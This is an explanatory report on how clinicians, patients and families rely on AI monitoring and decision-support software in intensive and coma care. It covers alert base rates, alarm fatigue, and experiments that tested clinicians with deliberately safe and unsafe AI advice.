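# Trust in AI Monitoring in Intensive and Coma Care: Clinicians, Patients and Families

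## AI at the intensive care bedside and what it means to rely on it

An intensive care unit (ICU), or critical care unit, treats hospital patients with life-threatening illness. Many need a machine to help them breathe or drugs to correct their blood pressure. Staff monitor patients almost continuously, and manufacturers and researchers have built software that searches the measurements for patterns it learned from earlier patients. Some programs estimate who is about to get worse. Others propose a treatment, interpret a brain recording, or summarize the patient's record. People in the field call all of this software artificial intelligence (AI), including some statistical methods that are decades old.

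Almost none of this software treats patients by itself. A nurse, doctor or relative decides whether to act on its output, and that decision can help or harm the patient. Whether they decide well depends on how often the software is right and whether they have any way to tell when it is wrong.

### The bed, the staff and the patient's voice

Tubes or wires connect the patient to nearly every machine around the bed. The monitor displays heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen level. A clip on the finger, called a pulse oximeter, measures the oxygen level through the skin. Pumps deliver drugs, fluid and liquid food. A ventilator assists or takes over breathing through a tube in the mouth or throat. For a patient with a brain injury, staff may add a probe through the skull to measure pressure, and an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from small metal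 discs on the scalp. The University of Michigan M-Safety Lab's *Hospital Unit Guide*, written for colleagues without clinical training, describes this equipment and gives a staffing ratio as low as one nurse to one or two patients.

The bedside nurse does most of the watching. According to UCLH's *Critical care explained*, a London hospital's guide for families, most patients have a dedicated bedside nurse for most of the time, while a senior doctor, the consultant, leads the plan of care. The consultant on duty usually changes every three to four days, and ward rounds are held in the morning and afternoon. So the consultant, who has the authority to change the plan, is often away from the bed and may have met the patient only the day before. Between rounds, the nurse must judge whether a change in the numbers is worth a call.

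Clinical judgement in intensive care is hard because it depends on many interacting measurements. In *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Drudi, Matta and colleagues give the example of a doctor who raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug and has to foresee its effect over several days in a patient who has a stiff heart and is on dialysis. They argue that no one copes well with this much data, which is the main argument for using software at the bedside.

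Most of the patients cannot take part in these decisions, though the proportion depends on when they are assessed. According to *Patient Information and Consent for Care in the Intensive Care Unit*, the vast majority at admission are unconscious, sedated or too close to death to state their wishes. A French study, *Criteria deemed important by ICU patients when designating a reference person*, also reports that most cannot express themselves. However, *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* cites earlier research in which only 17.8% of critically ill patients lacked decision-making capacity, the ability to understand and weigh a medical choice. The figures probably describe different patients at different times, since a deeply sedated patient may be able to follow a discussion a few days later. Brambilla, Ausili and colleagues (2025) note in *Communication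 difficulties in mechanically ventilated voiceless patients in intensive care units* that more ventilated patients are now awake, because units sedate them lightly or not at all. The breathing tube prevents these patients from speaking, so even those able to make decisions may have no easy way to communicate them.

Brain injury is the harder case. Clinicians separate arousal, which is being awake, from awareness, which is experiencing oneself or one's surroundings. *The Role of Life History Questionnaires in Defining Individualised Goals of Care* (Rodriguez Mateos, Diserens and colleagues, 2025) places the states that result from brain injury on a continuum. It begins with coma, in which the eyes stay closed and nothing wakes the person. In unresponsive wakefulness, formerly called the vegetative state, the eyes open but no behaviour shows awareness. In the minimally conscious state, signs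 of awareness come and go. At the lower end of this state, the person may follow an object with their eyes; at the upper end, they may obey a command or speak intelligibly. Doctors group these states as disorders of consciousness. The labels are based on behaviour, but some patients who show no response have hidden awareness, meaning that their brain activity follows spoken commands.

When patients cannot decide for themselves, a surrogate decides for them. *What Counts as a Surrogate Decision?* defines a surrogate as a person whom the patient chose beforehand, or whom the law assigns, to represent the patient's values, goals and wishes. In its code of ethics, the American Medical Association (AMA) asks doctors to help the surrogate reach a "substituted judgment", which is the choice this patient would have made, based on any written directive, the patient's views on how to live and their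 attitude to sickness. The surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests only if nobody can infer what the patient would have chosen.

British law gives relatives less power. HEXI, a University of Oxford website, explains that family members cannot consent to or refuse treatment for another adult unless they hold a formal legal power, so the treating clinician usually decides, in the patient's best interests. The FICM, the professional body for British intensive care doctors, gives "next of kin" no special status but expects doctors to consult the people close to the patient. A daughter in Chicago who receives a software forecast about her parent's recovery from coma may therefore have to decide on treatment herself, whereas in Leeds a doctor would ask for her view and usually make the decision. Both roles are hard on relatives. *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining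 Treatment of Critically Ill Patients* cites a finding that about 19% of ICU surrogates have moderate to severe long-term regret.

### Four kinds of software

AI programs for intensive care and coma patients differ in the data they use and the output they produce. For understanding reliance, what people do with the output matters more than the data or the output itself.

| Kind of software | Input | Output | What a person does next | Standing in 2026 |
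|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning system | Vital signs, laboratory results, the health record | A risk score or an alert | A nurse examines the patient and may call a doctor | Routine in most US hospitals |
| Treatment recommender | The same data, plus past treatments and doses | A proposed drug, dose or ventilator setting | A doctor orders it, changes it or declines it | Experimental in intensive care |
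| Classifier of brain recordings | EEG or brain scans | A label or a probability, for example that the brain responds to a command | A specialist interprets it, then doctors and family discuss the outlook | Experimental for detecting awareness |
| Language model that writes summaries | Clinical notes, results, recorded conversations | Text | A clinician checks it, corrects it and passes it on | Spreading fast in US hospitals; no separate figures for ICUs |

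Early warning systems are the most established use of AI at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* describes them reaching staff as pop-ups that somebody must acknowledge or as scores on a dashboard. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a wide gap between hospitals in the previous year's survey: 86% of those that belonged to a larger group had predictive AI in their electronic records, against 37% of independent ones.

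Both surveys cover whole hospitals. For intensive care, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) identified 36 AI devices on the American and European markets through a search of registers and websites in mid-2025. Prediction was the most common function, with 13 devices. One forecasts episodes of low blood pressure, and another estimates the risk that a patient will die or return within seven days of leaving the unit.

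Freyer and colleagues themselves stress that being on the market is weak evidence that a product benefits patients. They add that a score changes care only where the unit has tied it to a response, such as closer monitoring or early tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review of work up to December 2025, reports good statistical performance for software that predicts sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection) or acute lung failure. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the software gives a higher risk score to a patient who later develops the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and these systems mostly reach between 0.8 and a little over 0.9. Performance falls when researchers test the software on patients from elsewhere, and evidence that using it improves patients' outcomes remains limited.

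AI that recommends treatments is less common in intensive care than survey figures suggest. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 41% of hospitals reported using such AI, but that figure covers every department and every kind of recommendation. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies from mid-2020 to June 2024. Only 25 of them, or 2%, had put a model into a clinical setting, and in five of those the staff never saw the results. None of the 25 aimed to recommend treatment. All 49 studies with that aim had stopped at development or at tests on outside data, as had all 40 that used reinforcement learning, a method in which software works out a sequence of doses by scoring the outcomes that followed earlier ones. The closest to an exception were three studies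 that tested software for improving mechanical ventilation.

Berkhout and colleagues found no model in full routine use, yet Freyer and colleagues found three dozen products for sale. Freyer and colleagues plausibly explain this apparent conflict between the two reviews by noting that a manufacturer can obtain authorisation without publishing a peer-reviewed study, while most published models never become products. The software nurses use may therefore not be what researchers have written about.

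EEG machines are ordinary equipment, but software that reads the EEG of an unresponsive patient for signs of awareness is not, and none of the 36 devices has that as its stated use. Freyer and colleagues left out products whose makers did not name intensive care as a purpose, so the count could be missing a general EEG product. A nurse can check a warning from an early warning score by looking at the patient, and will see many such warnings in a year. A result about awareness may come only once, and nobody at the bedside can check it in the same way, because the lack of visible behaviour was the reason for the test.

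Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the most recent kind of AI to arrive and have spread the fastest. Richwine and colleagues report that the share of US hospitals using generative AI, which includes language models, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. The most common use is turning a recorded conversation into a clinical note (73% of hospitals). About a third use AI to draft discharge summaries (34%) or to summarise the chart for nurse handovers (33%). Berkhout and colleagues found 30 studies of language models in intensive care and none in the clinical workflow, but their search ended in June 2024, before most of that growth. It is not known how many ICUs now use these tools. One risk is that a consultant who takes over on the fourth day will read a summary that omits an event from the second day and have no reason to suspect a gap.

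### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will perform well, and researchers measure it by asking people. Reliance is acting on the system's output, so researchers measure it by observing behaviour. People often have one without the other. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert may still order antibiotics because hospital rules require a response, and a nurse who trusts the alert may not respond because they are busy with another patient. A survey in which staff express confidence in a tool is therefore poor evidence that they act on its output, and it provides no evidence that they should.

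A hospital should aim for appropriate reliance, meaning that staff follow the system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raising trust can move a unit towards or away from that goal, depending on how good the system is and which of its errors staff had been catching.

Over-reliance usually takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it. Drudi and colleagues imagine a patient whose circulation is failing. The software advises against a fluid bolus, a quick infusion that can restore blood flow, and a tired doctor accepts the advice without looking at the patient's skin. New, blotchy discolouration there would have shown that blood was not reaching the tissues and would have prompted treatment. The advice may have been sensible given the software's data, but because the doctor looked no further, the patient goes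 without fluid while the organs lose their blood supply.

Drudi and colleagues give an example of under-reliance in which a brief fault in the heart-rate trace sets off a false sepsis alert. The team recognises the error, but from then on everybody treats the system as unreliable and ignores the next ten alerts, which are valid. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice after seeing it fail, even where the software does better than people over the long run. For a patient with sepsis, the harm is delayed treatment. Distrust can also spread through a team, because one visible error makes people who have never used the tool trust it less.

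The doctor and the team in these cases had no way to tell a good output from a bad one at the moment of decision, though they lacked neither intelligence nor care. Some of the evidence for judging an output lies outside the software, like the skin in the first case. Some lies in the measurements. Pulse oximeters are less accurate in people with darker skin and can miss a low oxygen level, and a program that takes the reading as true will carry the error into its advice. Developers have tried to help by displaying which measurements weighed most in a score, but Drudi and colleagues doubt that this resolves much. A display may highlight a fast heart rate behind a sepsis warning, but a patient who is only short of fluid also has a fast heart rate, and the display cannot distinguish the two conditions.

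### What one alert is worth

Even a fairly good early warning system produces mostly false alerts when the event it predicts is rare. For example, a full ten-bed unit accumulates 1,000 patient-days in 100 days, and patients might deteriorate on 20 of them. A system with a sensitivity of 80% flags 80% of real deteriorations, so it would catch 16 of the 20. A specificity of 90% means that it correctly leaves 90% of uneventful days unflagged, so it would raise false alerts on 98 of the other 980 days. About 86% of its alerts would therefore be false.

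| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The software catches 16 of the 20 deteriorations and misses 4. It also flags 10% of the 980 uneventful days, which makes 98 false alerts. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 16 out of 114, or about 14%.

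The share of alerts that are correct depends on how sick the patients are as much as on the software. With 100 deteriorations in the same 1,000 days, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% would be correct. With only 5 deteriorations, the figure drops to about 4%. A hospital that buys a system based on results from a sicker population will therefore find that more of its alerts are false than it expected. Raising the alert threshold can increase the share of correct alerts, but the system then misses more deteriorations. With the table's 20 deteriorations, if a higher threshold raises specificity to 95% but lowers sensitivity to 60%, about 20% of alerts are correct and the system misses 8 deteriorations instead of 4. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because software that never produced an alert would be correct on 980 of the 1,000 days,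 compared with 898 for the system in the table.

A nurse with two patients on a twelve-hour shift covers about one patient-day of risk. She will meet a false alert roughly every ten shifts and a true one roughly every sixty, or once in five months at three shifts a week. She will learn from experience, correctly, that the alert is usually wrong, and if she dismisses every one she will be right 86% of the time. Many units have a heavier alert burden than this example, which counts at most one alert per patient per day. Software that recalculates every few minutes can produce far more, on top of the monitor's own alarms.

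Whether she should dismiss the alerts depends on what responding would involve. An alert raises the chance of deterioration from 2% to 14%, so there are about six false alerts for every true one. A response is therefore worthwhile only if its benefit in a real deterioration is more than six times the harm or lost time from a needless one. Looking at the patient for a minute easily meets that test, but giving a course of antibiotics or a litre of fluid may not.

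The 16 true alerts look just like the 98 false ones on the screen. If staff, worn down by false alarms, respond to one alert in four and cannot tell which are true, they would reach 4 of the 16. A system that detects 80% of deteriorations would then lead to action on only 20% of them. Alarm fatigue, the slower or weaker response that follows many false alarms, can thus make a working system ineffective even when each choice staff make is reasonable.

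A count of false alerts can be too high once staff begin to act on the alerts. If a nurse responds early and the patient recovers, the record shows no deterioration, and the alert may be counted as false in a simple tally. To know how often its system is right, a hospital has to check what staff did after each alert as well as what happened to the patient.

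## Experiments that give clinicians good and bad AI advice

On a working unit, it is hard to tell whether a doctor was right to follow the software, because nobody can know how the patient would have done with a different treatment. Researchers therefore prepare patient cases and write the advice themselves, deciding beforehand which advice is good and which is bad. They can then measure appropriate reliance directly by counting how often clinicians follow the good advice and reject the bad.

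### How far does advice move a decision?

In a common design, a clinician studies a case and commits to a decision, then sees the advice and decides again. When the decision is a dose, researchers can express the change as a score:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A score of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the software advises 300 ml, and the doctor settles on 150 ml, the score is 0.25, because the doctor moved 50 ml out of a possible 200 ml.

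| Treatment | Initial dose | Advised dose | Final dose | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid (ml per hour) | 100 | 300 | 150 | 0.25 |
| Noradrenaline (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Noradrenaline is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Both rows of this invented example have the same score, but in the lower one the doctor has doubled the dose of a powerful drug because of what may be a dangerous suggestion. The score is the distance the doctor moved towards the advice divided by the gap between the doctor's starting value and the advice, so it does not measure harm. It is also unreliable when doctor and software nearly agree. If the doctor starts at 100 ml, the software advises 110 ml and the doctor ends at 120 ml, the score is 2. If they agree exactly, the formula divides by zero.

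Other experiments compare clinicians who saw the advice with clinicians who did not, without asking for an initial decision. Those shown the advice see it before committing to a decision, which is closer to how most bedside software works.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated unit

The most lifelike of these experiments took place at Imperial College London, in a room fitted out as an intensive care bay. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. Each physician could examine a mannequin, read a live monitor and a paper chart, and question a nurse played by a researcher. The physician then chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. After seeing the AI's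 recommended doses on a screen, the physician answered again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

The researchers wrote every recommendation themselves, without using an AI, and each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, so that physicians could develop some trust in the system. The researchers told participants that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One was a large increase in vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

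Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones, so they let about 13 unsafe recommendations through and blocked about 44 safe ones. The study's abstract says physicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where they would not have stopped the recommendation and asked for a senior opinion. The study counted these as rejections because a senior would most likely have rejected the advice, though no senior came into the room to confirm this.

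The abstract compares the 92% with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% counts only outright stops. Physicians asked for senior help after 36% of safe recommendations, so a matching figure for safe advice would be at least 36%. They had also asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and this rose to 57% after unsafe advice. Many of the requests therefore came from doubt about the patient and would have happened without the software. The fair comparison is between outright stops, which were 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice.

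The physicians blocked 29% of the safe advice, probably in part because of ordinary disagreement about treatment rather than under-reliance on the AI. Experts do not agree on the best dose of fluid or vasopressor in sepsis, and the physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. The researchers could therefore have classed a dose as safe that a particular doctor would never give.

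Physicians could recognise a dose as too dangerous for a machine to give and still move their own dose towards it. They changed their prescription in 46% of all cases after seeing the advice. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour). The influence score did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advice, so any difference could be due to chance. Festor and colleagues note that the physicians whose doses moved most after unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would protect the patient if a senior colleague was available.

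Junior physicians, with under five years of intensive care experience, asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). As a result, the two groups stopped or escalated unsafe advice at similar rates (94% for juniors and 91% for seniors). In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse argued for accepting the AI's dose up to three times, following a script. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way to the nurse and accepted a recommendation they had just said they would stop. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward.

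Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses could overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The participants were also under no time pressure. They considered one patient at a time and, by the researchers' estimate, needed about seven minutes for each. The 83% figure for gross errors, measured in a quiet room, should therefore be read as near the upper end of what to expect from the same doctors at work.

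### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Developers who display reasons beside a recommendation hope clinicians will notice when the reasoning is wrong. The Imperial screen showed four explanations at once: a sentence on how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, a forecast of how the dose would change the risk of death, the five measurements that counted most, and the three past patients who most influenced the calculation.

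If doctors use explanations to catch errors, they should look at them more when the advice is bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with glasses that recorded where physicians looked, and got usable data from 19 of the 38. These physicians rested their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. They rested their gaze on the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, which was not a significant difference.

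That result is weak evidence because the researchers calculated afterwards that 19 participants were too few to detect a real difference. Participants did look at the explanations about a quarter more when the advice was unsafe. The experiment gives no sign that explanations protected anyone from bad advice, but it cannot rule out a small benefit.

After seeing unsafe advice, the physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more than they did after safe advice. They seem to have compared the dose with the picture of the patient they had already formed. That is enough to catch an absurd dose, but it would not catch an error that shows only on a second look at the patient, like the one in Drudi and colleagues' example, where the tired doctor never checked the patient's blotchy skin.

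Doctors' opinions of explanations also don't settle whether the explanations are useful. The 19 physicians rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch when 24 intensive care clinicians treated sepsis cases with AI advice. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI and in their own decisions, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with the AI.

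Brain scans allow a clearer test because each scan has a right answer. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. When the AI also explained its prediction by highlighting the parts of the image behind it, accuracy was 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

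Much of the current doubt about explanations comes from a 2023 JAMA trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave clinicians written cases (vignettes) with predictions from deliberately biased models, and showed some of the clinicians explanations too. Summing up experiments of this kind, Festor and colleagues write that explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. Explanations that raise clinicians' confidence are useful only if they raise it more for good advice than for bad, and none of these experiments shows that they do.

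### Taking part of the advice

A doctor can accept one part of a sepsis treatment plan and refuse another. The 24 clinicians in the 2023 study said what they were thinking as they worked. They received advice from the AI Clinician, a well-known research model trained on past patients' records. It sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and blood results. For each state, it selects the most promising of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It repeats this every four hours.

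Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Some relied on it, accepting at least part of it in every decision. Others considered each recommendation as a whole and either accepted or overrode it. The rest negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. Recording only "followed" or "not followed" would misclassify the negotiators. The study could not show whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody knew the best treatment for each case.

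Several of the same researchers took up that question in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a paper posted in October 2026 before peer review. They began with a different model. For any patient, it finds 100 similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died in hospital. This method can favour a treatment because doctors gave it to people who were already recovering. The researchers tried to limit the problem by comparing only patients who were about equally ill.

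In an initial test on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen, the model's recommendations scored better overall than the original doctors' decisions on a measure that gave most weight to survival. In complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the model's estimated score was lower than the doctors', though not significantly. This weakens the case for AI treatment advice, because doctors most want help with complex cases.

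The experiment itself used six complex cases, adapted from real patients. For each case, a physician had to choose one of 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Five experienced specialists, who did not see the AI's output, had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers called the highest-rated plan or plans "optimal". They enrolled US critical care physicians and analysed 228 complete responses. Each physician treated between four and six of the patients, one of them without AI, and saw advice in a single form:

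| What the physician saw | Physicians chose an optimal plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment: the one plan with the lowest predicted risk | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider: two or three low-risk plans | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid: one to three high-risk plans | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice led to significantly better decisions than having no AI. The single recommendation came closest, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 7.7%, above the usual limit of 5%. The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the list of options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the less directive forms to protect physicians' own judgement.

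In the table, physicians did much better with the software's advice (56.3%) than the software did alone (31.8%). That gap does not show that the advice helped, because physicians also did better than the software without any help (47.1%). Whether the advice improved their decisions depends on the comparison between 56.3% and 47.1%, which remains unsettled.

To find out how physicians had overcome poor advice, the researchers placed the plans on a grid with four choices for fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic, which removes fluid) and three for vasopressors (none, one or several). A plan counted as adjacent to the recommendation if it matched it on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the software advised no fluid and no vasopressor, then no fluid with one vasopressor was adjacent.

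Some of the AI's influence was over-reliance. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But more physicians also chose an adjacent plan when the advice was poor (38.8%, against 25.5% without AI), while far fewer did when it was good (21.3%, against 48.7%). Among physicians given poor advice, those who chose an adjacent plan were much more likely to choose an optimal one than those who chose a more distant plan. In one case, the share who made the vasopressor conditional on the patient's response to fluid rose by 24 percentage points. The software could not have recommended that plan because its options included no conditional treatments.

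Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They suggest that when a recommendation clashes with a physician's view, the physician reassesses the patient and then moves partway towards the recommendation. Comments from seven physicians support this. They wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. The group's earlier work is consistent with this explanation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied six intensive care teams and 25 physicians and found that pieces of AI information could affect thinking without being accepted or rejected, for instance by resolving a contradiction or bringing an alternative to mind.

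The evidence for adaptation is still tentative. The researchers added the grid analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result, and the increase in adjacent plans under poor advice could be due to chance. There were also only six patients. Moving one step away from a poor recommendation works well if the best plan is one step away, which depends on the cases the researchers chose. If the software had been badly wrong, going part of the way towards its recommendation would have made treatment worse. The physicians at Imperial whose vasopressor doses shifted after dangerous advice may have been partially accepting it in this way.

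The other two forms of advice brought less benefit. Physicians who saw several options to consider chose one of them more often than unaided physicians did, whether the list was good or poor. Some disliked getting conflicting suggestions with similar confidence. Warnings could also mislead physicians. When the options to avoid wrongly included a good plan, the share who chose that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

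### Wrong advice against the clock

Unlike these sepsis experiments, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) imposed a deadline. The researchers recruited 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency doctors but including five critical care physicians, and analysed the decisions of 34. Each clinician heard reports on 12 injured children and had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and a countdown clock allowed 30 seconds more.

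Some cases involved no AI. In others, a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In a third group, the screen gave the same summary and, at the end of the report, a recommendation on each decision. Each clinician was due to receive 12 recommendations, three of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They warned participants that the system sometimes made mistakes but did not say how often.

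Clinicians made the correct decision 64% to 68% of the time with the summary and recommendations, and 55% to 56% of the time without AI, depending on when they gave their final answer. The summary alone made no significant difference. The wrong recommendations did little harm because clinicians had often chosen an answer while the report was still running, and in about a third of cases they had moved on before any recommendation appeared.

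Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and ended with the wrong answer in 34 of them. In 26 of those 34, the clinician had already chosen that answer before seeing the advice. In two others, the clinician switched from the right answer to the wrong one after seeing the advice, and in the remaining six, the clinician gave a first answer only after seeing it. The bad advice therefore led to at most eight errors.

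The same early commitment also kept clinicians from using good advice. When clinicians had chosen a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they corrected their answer in 15 cases and kept it in 51. An experiment that counts only responses to bad advice can make clinicians who keep their first answer look vigilant, because it misses the good advice they reject.

### Withholding the advice most likely to be wrong

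To avoid misleading people with bad advice, software could stay silent when it is likely to be wrong, an approach engineers call selective prediction. This works well in calculations that combine separate records of what doctors and a model each decided. For example, in 2023 Farzaneh and colleagues reported in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* that doctors read chest X-rays more accurately than a model when the model was unsure. Having the model read first and pass uncertain images to a doctor performed better than either one alone. Such calculations assume that doctors who know the software has declined to answer will decide as they would without the software.

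Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians and cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. A model scored each cause from 0 to 100 for every patient. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it, and three of those six had at least one misleading score. One group of clinicians saw every score, while for the other group the system replaced the misleading scores with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

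These are the results for the conditions on which the model was misleading:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without having the condition | Left untreated despite having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw the misleading scores. Withholding the scores restored some of that accuracy and brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level. But patients who needed treatment went without it as often as when the misleading scores were shown. The clinicians seem to have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had first confirmed that they understood it didn't mean that. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm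 than an unnecessary one.

This test also favored selective prediction more than hospital use would. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones to mimic imperfection. A working system doesn't have the correct diagnoses, so it can hide only low-confidence predictions, and wrong predictions made with high confidence stay on the screen. However, the three cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain some of the drop from that baseline.

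When the system withheld scores, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support software at work, but by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians may learn from using such software what a missing score means. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

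### Why some clinicians catch the error and others do not

The experiments seem to disagree. Doctors at Imperial stopped most of the bad advice, whereas clinicians in the respiratory failure study followed enough of it to lose 12 points of accuracy. The tasks they faced were very different:

| Experiment | What was wrong with the bad advice | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme dose, in 2 of 6 cases | No pressure | Physicians stopped 83%, though some doses still shifted |
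| Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) | Plausible plan that specialists rated below the best | Online, median 106 seconds per case | More physicians chose the poor plan, but more also chose a plan next to it |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Wrong call on a borderline decision, in 3 of 12 recommendations | Countdown clock | Few clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Misleading score for a hard diagnosis, in 3 of 6 cases | Online, about 20 minutes in all | Accuracy fell from 62% to 50% |

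Whether clinicians caught bad advice depended a good deal on how obvious the error was. An intensive care doctor knows the usual range for noradrenaline and can see at once that a dose lies far outside it. A misleading pneumonia score is harder to spot in a breathless patient with several possible diagnoses. The clinicians in that study were right only 62% of the time without AI, so many had no firm answer of their own to compare with the score. Human review therefore works worst on hard cases, where clinicians are least able to recognise an error. On sepsis, at least, the software was also weaker on those cases, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human review will make up for weak software.

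It also matters whether clinicians decide before they see the advice. The Imperial physicians had to name a dose first, and most clinicians in the trauma experiment had answered before a recommendation appeared. In the respiratory failure study, clinicians saw the scores before they had to decide. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide first made them less likely to accept advice, right or wrong. A hospital that required clinicians to decide first would probably see less automation bias but more neglect of good advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the software is right when the clinician is wrong.

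The effect of time pressure probably also depends on whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with people who were not experts in the task. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were worse at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, participants decided first, and those with less time were more likely to keep their own answer. Time pressure seems to make people stick with whichever answer comes first. The trauma clinicians saw the patient before the AI's advice, but a nurse who learns of a problem from an alert sees the software's output first, so the trauma result offers little reassurance in her case.

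These experiments are all short, but staff use a system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 had addressed how users' behaviour changes over time. They split the total effect of advice into the effect of seeing it for the first time and the effect of getting used to it. For example, suppose a tool raises correct decisions by 8 percentage points on first use, but growing complacency removes 5 of those points over six months. The real benefit is then 3 points, but a one-hour experiment would measure 8. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", the difference between people who lose the tool after long use and people who never had it, which would show whether staff had become worse at working alone.

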